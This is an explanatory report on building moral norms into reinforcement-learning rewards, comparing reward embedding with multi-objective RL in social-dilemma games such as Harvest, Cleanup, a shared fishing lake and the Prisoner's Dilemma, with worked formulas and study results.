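# Moral Rewards and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Pro-Social Agents

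## Rewards, objectives and shared-resource dilemmas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. A designer who also wants the agent to respect a moral norm can add a bonus or penalty to the reward, or keep a separate score for the norm and set an explicit rule for trading one score against the other. Researchers often study both designs in simulated worlds where several agents draw on the same resource. In their review of the field, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) found that the fair sharing of resources was the only family of test cases that had seen substantial use.

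*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates five fishers who share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they decide simultaneously and privately how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, but if the stock drops below 5 tons, it collapses and yields nothing more. Catching 10 tons each is sustainable because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If one fisher takes 20 tons instead, that fisher gains 10 tons, but the lake holds 80 tons the next month instead of 100. Split evenly, that shortfall means each fisher loses 4 tons. Over these two months, any one of the five would therefore gain more than they lose by overfishing.

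Suppose a norm limits everyone to 10 tons of catch a month. The task reward is the catch in tons, and the moral reward is −1 for every ton above the limit. Under reward embedding, the designer adds the two rewards, with some weight on the moral one, and the agent learns only from the sum. At a weight of 2, a catch of 20 tons earns 20 − 20 = 0 and a catch of 10 tons earns 10. Under multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), the agent receives both numbers, (20, −10) for the large catch and (10, 0) for the small one, and a separate rule ranks the pairs. If that rule is simple enough, the two approaches are equivalent.

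### The learning loop and the Markov game

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (here, the stock of fish) and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. What it tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

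$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) set the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, to 0.99 per step. A reward 100 steps away then counts for 37 per cent of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent. Episodes in these games commonly last 1,000 steps, so the later losses from ruining a resource barely reduce the return calculated when the agent ruins it.

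One common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it shifts the estimate a little way, set by a learning rate α, towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \bigl( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \bigr)$$

With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all agents' actions. Agents may see only part of the state. Because the next state depends on every agent's action, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) defines the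 value of one agent's policy relative to the other agents' policies. An agent's best response is the policy with the highest return when the other agents' policies are fixed. When every agent plays a best response, the group is at a Nash equilibrium, and no agent can increase its return by changing only its own policy.

An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, point out that even an agent that foresees this outcome cannot prevent it by its own restraint. It gives up its harvest and still suffers from everyone else's overuse.

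### From one reward to a vector

In MORL each agent's reward is a vector with one entry per objective, here the task reward and the moral reward, so its returns are vectors too. Unlike two numbers, two vectors may have no order. For example, (20, −10) is better than (10, 0) on the catch but worse on the norm. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) says that one policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. If an episode lasted one month, a catch of 5 tons (5, 0) would not be on the front, because (10, 0) dominates it, but catches of 10 and 20 tons would both be on it.

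Choosing between those two takes a further judgement. A scalarisation function, which some authors call a utility function, expresses that judgement as a rule for turning each vector into one number. The simplest is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_{\text{task}} \, r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{moral}} \, r_{\text{moral}}$$

Only the ratio of the weights affects the choice, so the task weight can be set to 1. The large catch then scores 20 − 10w and the small catch scores 10, so they tie at w = 1. Overfishing scores higher when w is below 1, and restraint scores higher when w is above 1.

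Weighted sums are convenient in practice because weighting the rewards at each step gives the same result as weighting the totals at the end, which reduces the problem to one with a single reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues note that every standard algorithm then applies, along with its convergence proofs. However, a weighted sum can only select policies on the convex hull, which may leave out parts of the Pareto front.

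A non-linear rule generally has to be applied to the accumulated return rather than to each step's reward, as Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a rule might forgive the first 10 tons of excess catch in a year and punish the rest heavily. Whether a given ton is punished then depends on what the agent caught in earlier months. The designer must also decide whether to apply the rule to average returns (SER) or to each episode's return (ESR).

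The two designs differ in when they combine the objectives. In reward embedding, the designer scores task and norm separately but combines the scores before training, and the deployed agent has a single policy. MORL keeps the rewards as a vector during training. If the designer already knows the trade-off, the algorithm applies it during training and returns one policy. If not, the algorithm can learn a set of policies for different trade-offs, and someone picks one at deployment.

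### Greed, fear and the social dilemma

The lake is a social dilemma, a situation in which individual incentives conflict with the common good. In the smallest version, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and there are four possible payoffs. Each player gets the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S, an outcome known in this literature as exploitation.

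Leibo and colleagues require R to exceed both P and S, and 2R to exceed T + S, so that steady cooperation yields more than taking turns exploiting each other. The game must also contain at least one motive to defect, either greed or fear. Greed means that exploiting a cooperator yields a higher payoff than cooperating with them (T > R). Fear means that defecting against a defector yields a higher payoff than cooperating with them (P > S). *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) uses three classic games that separate these motives.

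| Game | R | S | T | P | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Greed and fear |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (Chicken) | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Fear |

The distinction matters when designing a moral reward because a penalty for exploiting a cooperator lowers only T. Subtracting 2 points from T in the Prisoner's Dilemma removes the greed motive, but P still exceeds S. The resulting game has the motive structure of the Stag Hunt, in which an agent that distrusts its partner still has reason to defect.

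When agents share a lake or an orchard, no single action counts as defecting, so Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of whole policies. They measure a behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks its rival, and call policies below one threshold cooperative and policies above another defecting. A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if its long-run payoffs under these policies satisfy the social dilemma inequalities.

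In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) replace the payoff table with a Schelling diagram for larger groups. The diagram shows what a player would earn by cooperating or by defecting, depending on how many others cooperate. Fear appears as an advantage to defecting when few others cooperate, and greed as an advantage to defecting when many do.

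Hughes and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of dilemma. In a commons dilemma, individuals are tempted to take a benefit that depletes a shared resource, and cooperating means refraining. In a public-goods dilemma, individuals must give something up to provide a benefit everyone enjoys. An agent that does nothing is therefore harmless in a commons dilemma but free-rides in a public-goods dilemma. This means a norm that only prohibits can work for a commons, but a public good needs a norm that gets someone to act.

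### Harvest and Cleanup

Two grid-world games, one from each family, recur throughout this research. In both, an apple is worth 1 point to whoever eats it.

Harvest, or Commons Harvest, is the commons dilemma and goes back to Perolat and colleagues. An eaten apple may grow back, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain nearby. A patch that loses its last apple stays bare until the episode ends. The regrowth probabilities vary between implementations. For example, those in Hughes and colleagues differ from those in *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

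| Apples within two cells | Regrowth chance per step, Hughes and colleagues | Regrowth chance per step, Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 0.025 |

In the first version, a new apple takes 20 steps to appear on average when three neighbours are left, and 200 when only one is left. In the second version, the average waits are 40 steps and 1,000 steps, and a usual episode lasts about 1,000 steps. Thinning a patch therefore slows regrowth well before the patch is stripped.

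Cleanup is a public-goods dilemma. Apples grow in an orchard that depends on a river (called an aquifer in the original description). They grow more slowly as waste builds up in the water, and past a certain level none grow. Agents can clear the waste, but cleaning earns no reward and takes time away from harvesting apples.

In the version by Hughes and colleagues, a new patch of waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until waste covers 40 per cent of the river. The episode begins with the river already saturated, so no one earns an apple until someone cleans. Guo and colleagues start with a clean river and hold back the pollution for 50 steps. If d is the polluted share of the river, their regrowth probability is

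$$P = \alpha \cdot \min\left(\max\left(\frac{\theta_d - d}{\theta_d - \theta_r},\, 0\right),\, 1\right)$$

The maximum growth rate is α. Growth stays at α while d is at or below the restoration threshold θ_r, then falls linearly to zero as d rises to the depletion threshold θ_d. Because of such differences, raw scores from two implementations cannot be compared directly.

Punishment also varies between studies. Perolat and colleagues gave agents a beam that removes its target from play for 25 steps, while the agent that fires it loses only time. In both games, Hughes and colleagues replaced this with a fine that takes 1 point from the agent that fires and 50 from the agent it hits. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) keeps those amounts in its version of Harvest. Each hit therefore lowers the group's total by 51 points without removing any apples. Apples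 and fines make up the task reward, and the designer adds any moral reward.

### Measuring what a group achieves

A single agent's return shows how well that agent is doing. For a group with mixed motives, Perolat and colleagues argue, no single number is adequate, and they propose several. The ones that matter most here are these:

- Collective return is the sum of all agents' returns. Some authors divide it by the length of the episode.
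- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. For N agents with returns $G_i$ it is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |G_i - G_j|}{2N \sum_i G_i}$$

- Minimum return is the return of the worst-off agent.
- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A low value means that they ate early and found little later.
- Survival rate, from the fishing simulation, is the share of runs in which the stock lasts the full 12 months.

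Equality is 1 when all agents have the same return and 0.2 when one agent out of five takes everything. The formula assumes that returns are not negative, but heavy fines can make them negative.

Three ways of fishing the lake for a year show how much the measures can differ. In the first, four fishers take 12 tons a month each and the fifth takes 2. In the second, each of the five takes a cautious 8 tons a month. In the third, each takes 20 tons in the first month, which empties the lake.

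| Outcome | Collective return | Equality | Minimum return | Survives 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 600 | 0.84 | 24 | Yes |
| Cautious | 480 | 1 | 96 | Yes |
| Stripped | 100 | 1 | 20 | No |

The uneven year ranks first on collective return but last on equality, where the cautious and ruined years score the same. On minimum return, the cautious year ranks first and the uneven year just above the ruined one. Mohamed and colleagues add Nash welfare, a geometric mean that rises with both output and balance. By their formula, the uneven year scores about 101 and the cautious year about 96, a lead of about 5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent on collective return.

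Papers also differ over when to compare the agents. If two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma take turns exploiting each other, one gets 4 and the other 1 in every round. Over an even number of rounds their returns are identical, and the formula above gives perfect equality. Tennant and colleagues use a two-player variant of the index to score each round, then add up the scores. Each round in this example scores 0.4. Mohamed and colleagues instead average each agent's return over many episodes before comparing, so that their measure distinguishes a group that rotates an unpleasant job from one that always leaves it to the same agent.

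Some researchers then combine the measures into one score. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and over-usage for the fishing lake, and a weighted score that emphasises survival and low over-usage. Such a score is a scalarisation, and changing the weights could swap the first two rows in the table above.

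A measure can also serve as a reward. Tennant and colleagues' collective return is the running total of the reward their utilitarian agent learns from, and their equality score is the running total for an agent that values equality. Machine-ethics researchers separate two tasks in designing any moral reward. The designer must specify which acts or outcomes are rewarded and by how much, and must then build the reward into learning so that an agent pursuing it behaves ethically, a step that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call ethical embedding. Either task can go wrong even when the other is done well. A limit of 12 tons per fisher is a bad specification, since five fishers who each catch the full amount will empty the lake by the third month. A limit of 10 tons is sound, but at a weight of 0.5 a catch of 20 tons still scores 15, while a catch of 10 scores 10, so the agent will learn to exceed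 the limit.

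## Writing a moral norm as a reward

To specify a moral reward, a designer has to decide what the norm measures. The reward for a norm about consequences depends on the payoffs an action produced, while the reward for a norm about duties depends on the action itself and the circumstances in which the agent took it. Most machine-ethics research on learning agents uses moral rewards of this kind. In the review by Vishwanath and colleagues, 22 papers modified the reward function to get ethical behaviour, while 8 modified the policy. In most of the reviewed papers, the researchers did not say which moral theory they had in mind.

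The approach is about a decade old. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (2016), Abel, MacGlashan and Littman argued that reinforcement learning is general enough to describe an ideal ethical agent, one that considers other people's preferences while still learning what they are. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Wu and Lin derived a policy from records of human behaviour, assuming that most of what people do is ethical, and used it to add a hand-tuned bonus or penalty to the task reward. This is reward embedding, which merges task and norm before training. Methods for calculating how large the moral term must be came later. According to the survey *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Wu and Lin's extra term rewards ethical decisions, punishes unethical ones and is neutral when ethics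 is not involved. They tested it in three toy scenarios, one about fetching milk and two about driving. Their agents beat the human policies at positive ethical acts such as saving people, and remained competitive on the task.

### Five moral rewards

Tennant and colleagues started from moral theories and wrote a formula for each. Their agents play a two-player game over many rounds. In the table, $r_M$ is the moral agent's payoff in the current round and $r_O$ is its opponent's.

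| Agent | Moral reward in each round | What the agent must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $r_M + r_O$ | Both payoffs |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | Its own action and the opponent's previous one |
| Equality | $1 - \dfrac{\lvert r_M - r_O \rvert}{r_M + r_O}$ | Both payoffs |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | Its own action |
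| Mixed | β × equality reward + (1 − β) × kindness reward, with the kindness reward rescaled to 1 | Both payoffs and its own action |

Utilitarianism judges an act by the total welfare it produces. Deontological ethics judges it by whether it breaks a duty, here the duty not to defect against someone who has just cooperated. Virtue ethics concerns character, which Tennant and colleagues represent by equality and kindness, separately and together. They set the bonus and the penalty at 5 because that is about the largest payoff in any of their games. For comparison, a selfish agent learns from $r_M$ alone.

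In the Prisoner's Dilemma, four of the formulas give these scores:

| Agent's move, opponent's move | Payoffs | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness | Mixed (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1, 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The deontological score is missing because it depends on the previous round.

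An agent that knows the payoff table can work out both players' payoffs from their moves. In an orchard or a fishery, it would have to see what everyone else collects. Inequity aversion, a reward that penalises gaps between agents' earnings, also requires this. Mohamed and colleagues study cooperation among agents that cannot observe one another's rewards. The kindness reward avoids the problem because the agent only needs to know its own actions. However, the designer must label each action as kind or unkind, and in a game like Harvest no single action counts as cooperating.

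A bonus for each cooperative act is also a thin model of virtue. Tennant and colleagues write the virtue into the reward, whereas Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, separates the two. His agents live on an island and cross bridges to find food, at the risk of drowning or starving. Each agent has three virtues (courage, generosity and honesty), represented as dispositions on a scale from −1 (deficiency) to +1 (excess). These dispositions determine whether the agent rescues a drowning neighbour, shares food or tells the truth about where food grows. A separate reward depends on the outcome and might count praise and blame from other agents. The learning system uses this reward to strengthen or weaken whichever virtue produced the act. The designer thus specifies a goal, and the agent learns how generous to be in pursuing it.

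### Why the cooperators are easy to exploit

The utilitarian reward counts the opponent's payoff as heavily as the agent's own. A more general version gives the opponent's payoff a weight w:

$$r = r_M + w \, r_O$$

At w = 0 the agent is selfish, and at w = 1 it is utilitarian. In the Prisoner's Dilemma its choices are worth:

| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent cooperates | 3 + 3w | 4 + w |
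| Opponent defects | 1 + 4w | 2 + 2w |

In both rows, cooperation scores higher when 2w > 1, or w > 1/2. Whatever the opponent does, defecting gives the agent 1 more point and the opponent 2 fewer, and the threshold is the ratio of those two numbers. Above it, neither greed nor fear gives the agent a motive to defect. The same threshold applies in the other two games, where an agent needs w above 1/2 to resist exploiting a cooperator (Volunteer's Dilemma) or to cooperate with a defector (Stag Hunt). A related measure in game theory, the selfishness level, captures how strongly a game's payoffs encourage self-directed behaviour. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) uses it to derive conditions under which a dilemma can be resolved.

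An agent that prefers cooperation whatever the other does will also cooperate with a defector. At w = 1, its reward is 5 when a defector exploits it and 4 when it defects in return, so it has no incentive to retaliate. A selfish opponent earns 4 by defecting against such an agent and 3 by cooperating, and is never punished for defecting. The pair is then at a Nash equilibrium with payoffs of 4 for the opponent and 1 for the agent. Raising w does not help, because it only strengthens the agent's preference for cooperating with a defector. The kindness agent has the same problem, since its reward is 5 for cooperating with anyone and 0 for defecting.

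### What the agents learned

Tennant and colleagues tested every pairing of the six agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Each pair played 10,000 rounds in each of 100 runs with different random seeds. The agents used tabular Q-learning. The state was the pair of moves from the previous round, so each agent's table held only eight estimates. Both agents began by acting at random and steadily reduced exploration to zero by the last round. The rates below describe that last round.

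The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents cooperated with one another in every run of all three games. In every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a selfish learner, they cooperated and the learner defected.

| Game | Selfish agent exploits one of the four cooperative types | Two selfish agents both defect | Two equality agents both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 100% | 100% | 50% |
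| Volunteer's Dilemma | 56–57% | At most 25% | 40% |
| Stag Hunt | At most 43% | 36% | 48% |

The payoffs only partly support reading the first column as evidence that moral agents are safer in the last two games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a selfish agent facing a constant cooperator earns 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating, so an agent that had learned its best response would exploit its partner every time. In the Stag Hunt, exploiting the partner earns 4 and cooperating earns 5, so such an agent would never exploit its partner. Both rates therefore partly reflect incomplete learning.

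In the appendices to *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas* (2023), Tennant and colleagues also matched their learners against fixed programs, including tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. At the study's discount factor of 0.9, steady cooperation with tit for tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Steady defection is worth only 22, from 4 in the first round and a discounted 2 in each later one. The selfish learner still defected in all 100 runs. Apparently, 10,000 rounds were too few for it to discover that tit for tat makes steady defection worth less than cooperation.

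The deontological agent's record is also less clear-cut than the 100 per cent suggests. Its norm forbids defecting against a cooperator, but both moves score 0 against a defector, so the reward gives it no reason to keep cooperating. When the researchers paired it with a program that always defects, half the runs ended in mutual defection, whereas the same program exploited the utilitarian, kindness and mixed agents in every run. The selfish learner's complete exploitation of the deontological agent probably depends on how the algorithm settled the tie between the two moves, as well as on the norm.

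The norm-based rewards have the practical advantage of needing less exploration. In another appendix, the researchers replaced the heavy early exploration with a constant rate of 5 per cent and had each type of agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own type. The deontological and kindness agents still learned to cooperate. Pairs of utilitarian agents reached each of the four possible outcomes in about a quarter of the runs, because early experience fixed their estimates before they had tried the alternatives. A reward that depends on the agent's own conduct gives a clear signal from the start, whereas one that depends on joint payoffs also varies with what the other player does.

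None of this shows which moral theory leads to better results. Mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff in all three games, and it also satisfies the duty, the kindness bonus and the equality score. Consistent with this, the deontological, kindness and mixed agents matched the utilitarian agent on collective return, which only the utilitarian agent was trained to maximise. An experiment to separate the theories would need a game in which the right act depends on the theory.

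### Why the equality agent produced less equality

The equality agent comes closest to defending itself. Its reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 1 when the two moves match and 0.4 when they differ, so its best response is to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Facing a selfish agent, it defected in every run and avoided exploitation. But mutual defection scores as high on equality as mutual cooperation, even though each agent earns 2 instead of 3. Two equality agents ended up defecting against each other half the time.

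Even so, Tennant and colleagues found that the equality agent did worse on equality than the other moral agents in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it still exploited the four cooperative types in 15 to 20 per cent of runs at the end of training, although defecting against a partner that always cooperates lowers its own reward from 1 to 0.4. Over its last 20 moves against the utilitarian agent, it always defected in 9 per cent of runs and alternated between cooperating and defecting in another 11 per cent. Its Q-value estimates had not yet settled.

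The formula may explain why the equality agent learned slowly. Early in training its opponent moves at random, so cooperating and defecting both earn it an average of 0.7. It has no difference in reward to learn from until the opponent becomes predictable. The utilitarian agent can learn from the first round because it averages 5.5 for cooperating and 4.5 for defecting.

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas* reports that when the researchers extended training to 50,000 rounds, the equality agent settled on full cooperation in every run. Its reward favours this when the partner always cooperates. The result is harder to explain for two equality agents, because their reward favours matching each other but doesn't favour cooperation over defection. Swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" leaves all four of their scores unchanged.

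### A mixed agent with a single reward

People rarely have only one virtue, so Tennant and colleagues also built a mixed agent. They describe it as multi-objective, but under this report's definitions it uses reward embedding, because the designer combines equality and kindness in a fixed weighted sum before training.

With equal weights, the mixed agent behaved almost exactly like the kindness agent in all three games and was just as easy to exploit. The two virtues conflict only when the opponent defects, and kindness outweighs equality every time they do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting in return raises the equality score by 0.6, which adds 0.3 to the reward at a weight of one half, while cooperating adds 0.5 from the kindness bonus of 1.

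By the same calculation, the agent should begin to defend itself once β, the weight on equality, passes 0.625 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers saw a change only above 0.8, where the agent behaved like a pure equality agent. Incomplete learning could explain the gap. While the opponent is still moving at random, the equality terms cancel out and the kindness bonus favours cooperation at any β below 1, so the agent may first learn to cooperate, and training may end before it unlearns this. No weight in these tests produced an agent that was both reliably kind to cooperators and protected from defectors.

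Only the utilitarian agent is rewarded for its own payoff, at a fixed weight equal to the opponent's. The deontological, kindness, equality and mixed agents are not. The equality reward depends on payoffs only through their relative difference, and the deontological and kindness rewards do not depend on them at all. A kindness agent would cooperate even if it lost a thousand points a round by doing so. The experiment therefore compares agents that follow different moral rewards, but does not test how much task reward an agent will give up to respect a norm. Tennant and colleagues suggest mixing selfish and moral objectives as a next step, and later work with language models has done so.

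### Letting agents choose their partners

Defectors might no longer benefit from exploiting cooperators if cooperators could refuse to play with them. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, tested populations of 16 agents that choose their own partners. They kept the selfish agent and the four single-norm moral agents, and added an antisocial opposite of each moral type. For example, one earns a bonus for defecting against cooperators, and another tries to minimise the total payoff. Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each other type.

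In every episode, each agent saw everyone else's last move, picked a partner and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs were harsher than before, with 0 for an exploited cooperator and 1 each for mutual defection. Instead of tables, the agents used two neural networks, one to choose partners and one to play, and both learned from the same reward. Training lasted 30,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

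Cooperation was highest, at about 70 per cent, in the populations with a utilitarian or a kindness majority. With a deontological majority it was about 60 per cent, because the deontological agents mostly picked antisocial partners, which then defected against them. The deontological agents themselves cooperated almost all the time. They earned less from the game than any other type, but often did very well when measured by their own moral reward.

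This follows from the norm. The deontological agent loses 5 points if it defects against a partner whose last move was to cooperate. The researchers had every agent act at random 5 per cent of the time, and half of those random moves are defections. A deontological agent that otherwise always cooperates therefore loses an average of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 points each time it picks a cooperator. It cannot violate the norm with a defector, so it loses nothing. Because the norm covers how to treat a cooperator but not whom to play with, the agent learned to avoid the penalty by picking defectors.

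Selfish agents mostly defected, but among a majority of equality agents they cooperated nearly 40 per cent of the time, about as often as the equality agents themselves. Among a utilitarian majority, their cooperation fell to 10 per cent in the second half of training, as one would expect if the selfish agents had learned that utilitarian agents cooperate regardless.

Whether choosing partners reduced exploitation is still unknown. Tennant and colleagues did not test the same populations with randomly assigned partners, and their two-player results are not directly comparable because those experiments used different payoffs and a different algorithm. They found that exploitation remained common. Prosocial agents generally earned less from the game than selfish and antisocial ones, and many agents chose selfish partners about as often as any others.

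Partner choice has worked better where it favours cooperators. Tennant and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which it led a population of purely selfish agents to cooperate, since a selfish agent benefits from a cooperative partner and tends to pick one. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) studies agents that learn by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the policy directly. It proves that two partner-selection rules promote cooperation when the designer enforces them and behaviour in the population varies enough. In the long run, the learners end up near full cooperation or full defection. The deontological agents had no such rule and learned whom to choose from their moral reward, which made defectors the safer partners.

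## Rewards that depend on what other agents receive

When no single action in a game counts as cooperating, a designer can define the norm by what agents earn, so that the moral reward depends on how one agent's earnings compare with everyone else's. Hughes and colleagues applied this approach to shared-resource games by adapting a model of human fairness that the economists Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999.

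Most of the work that followed uses reward embedding, so task and norm merge before training.

### Envy and guilt

In a group of N agents, the model replaces agent i's task reward $r_i$ with

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \max(r_j - r_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \max(r_i - r_j,\, 0)$$

The first term is the agent's own task reward. The second adds up how far each better-off agent is ahead, divides the total by N − 1, the number of other agents, and multiplies the result by α. The third does the same for the agents that are behind, with weight β. Hughes and colleagues loosely call the second term envy and the third guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people mind being behind more than being ahead, so α should exceed β.

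Suppose three agents harvest 10, 6 and 2 apples. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results, the agents learn from these rewards:

| Apples | Envy | Guilt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.05 × (4 + 8)/2 = 0.3 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 5 × 4/2 = 10 | 0.05 × 4/2 = 0.1 | −4.1 |
| 2 | 5 × (8 + 4)/2 = 30 | 0 | −28 |

The third agent can raise its total by harvesting more, but also by making the others poorer. If it fines the leader, it loses 1 point and the leader loses 50, leaving the third agent with 1 and the leader with −40. The third agent's total rises from −28 to about −12.5, although it has fewer points than before. Hughes and colleagues observed this kind of levelling down in a small two-player test. One player had twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer player could press a button that destroyed any apples the richer one had not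 yet eaten. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples.

The formula also assumes that everyone is paid at the same moment. In an orchard, two agents might take turns eating one apple each. They are equally well fed, but at every step one has just earned 1 and the other 0. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time:

$$e_j^t = \gamma \lambda \, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

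Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a second decay rate that the designer chooses. If their product is 0.95, the two agents' running totals settle at about 10.3 and 9.7, a gap of about 5 per cent. The running totals are used only in the comparisons, not in the agent's own task reward.

Smoothing also increases the effect of the weights. At a decay of 0.95, one apple adds 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 to an agent's running total, summed over time. If the agent stays ahead of everyone, the guilt penalty for each apple is therefore 0.05 × 20 = 1, which cancels the apple's reward (ignoring discounting).

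### What the two terms did in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C, an algorithm that adjusts a policy using a learned estimate of future reward. Each agent saw a 15-by-15-cell window around itself, plus every agent's smoothed rewards. Ordinary A3C agents failed to cooperate in either game.

Guilt worked best in Cleanup. Groups of five guilty agents found solutions in which two of them consistently cleaned the river, and collective return was high. An agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others to eat. Envy did not help. An envious agent can fine a free-rider, but the fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

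The drawback is that guilt needs company. Hughes and colleagues give a simple model of the short term, in which a cooperator earns c and a defector earns d, with d greater than c. If a share p of the group cooperates, a defector is ahead of the group average by (d − c)p. With guilt it earns

$$d - \beta (d - c)\, p$$

This falls below c only when p exceeds 1/β. At an effective weight of 2, for example, half the group must already be cooperating before guilt makes defection unattractive. When nearly everyone defects, a defector receives barely more than the average and so incurs little guilt. In Cleanup, early learning tends to produce several cooperators, so guilt can discourage defection. In Harvest, early learning does not produce them, and guilt brought only a small improvement.

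Envy was much more effective in Harvest, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the others for overharvesting, and the orchard lasted. The fines greatly reduced the group's collective return, so the agents ate far more apples than that figure suggests.

Envy can also do more damage than the overharvesting it deters. Mohamed and colleagues used a different learning algorithm to train seven agents in Harvest with the same kind of reward, and the agents' collective return averaged −1,935. They either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another.

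### Why the timing of the signal matters

Hughes and colleagues then delayed the moral reward until some time after the inequality that caused it. With this delay, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and envy no longer helped in Harvest.

An agent that strips a patch of apples is rewarded at once but loses out much later, after hundreds of other actions by itself and its neighbours. Working out which action caused the loss is known as temporal credit assignment. Inequity aversion makes this easier because an agent that takes too much gets ahead of the others immediately, so a guilty agent is penalised at once and an envious neighbour has a reason to fine it then. If the moral reward worked only by making defection less rewarding overall, delaying it should have left much of the benefit intact. It did not, which suggests that the moral reward helps mainly by giving early feedback. A designer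 who scores fairness only at the end of an episode might therefore specify the right norm and still see no change in behaviour.

However, an early warning based on past rewards can be wrong about future ones. In Cleanup, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even if apples are about to grow for the cleaner. Mohamed and colleagues found that with a strong penalty for being ahead, agents that saw everyone's true rewards stopped eating altogether. To address this, they added an estimate of the reward each agent could expect from its current position.

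Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, compare agents' future returns instead of their past earnings. Their agents value both other agents' returns and an even split. During training, a score combining these two concerns replaces the ordinary return in the learning update. In Cleanup and Harvest, these agents achieved higher collective reward and a more equal distribution than inequity-averse agents. Altruism mainly encouraged them to contribute, and fairness encouraged them to contribute mutually.

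### Why not reward the group total?

Giving every agent the sum of all the agents' rewards would be simpler. No agent could then gain at the group's expense, so the dilemma would disappear in principle. But learning from such a reward is difficult because each agent's own contribution is hard to detect. If each of an agent's four partners independently eats an apple with probability one half at every step, their combined harvest has a standard deviation of 1 apple, as large as the effect of the agent's own apple. With 16 partners, it is 2 apples.

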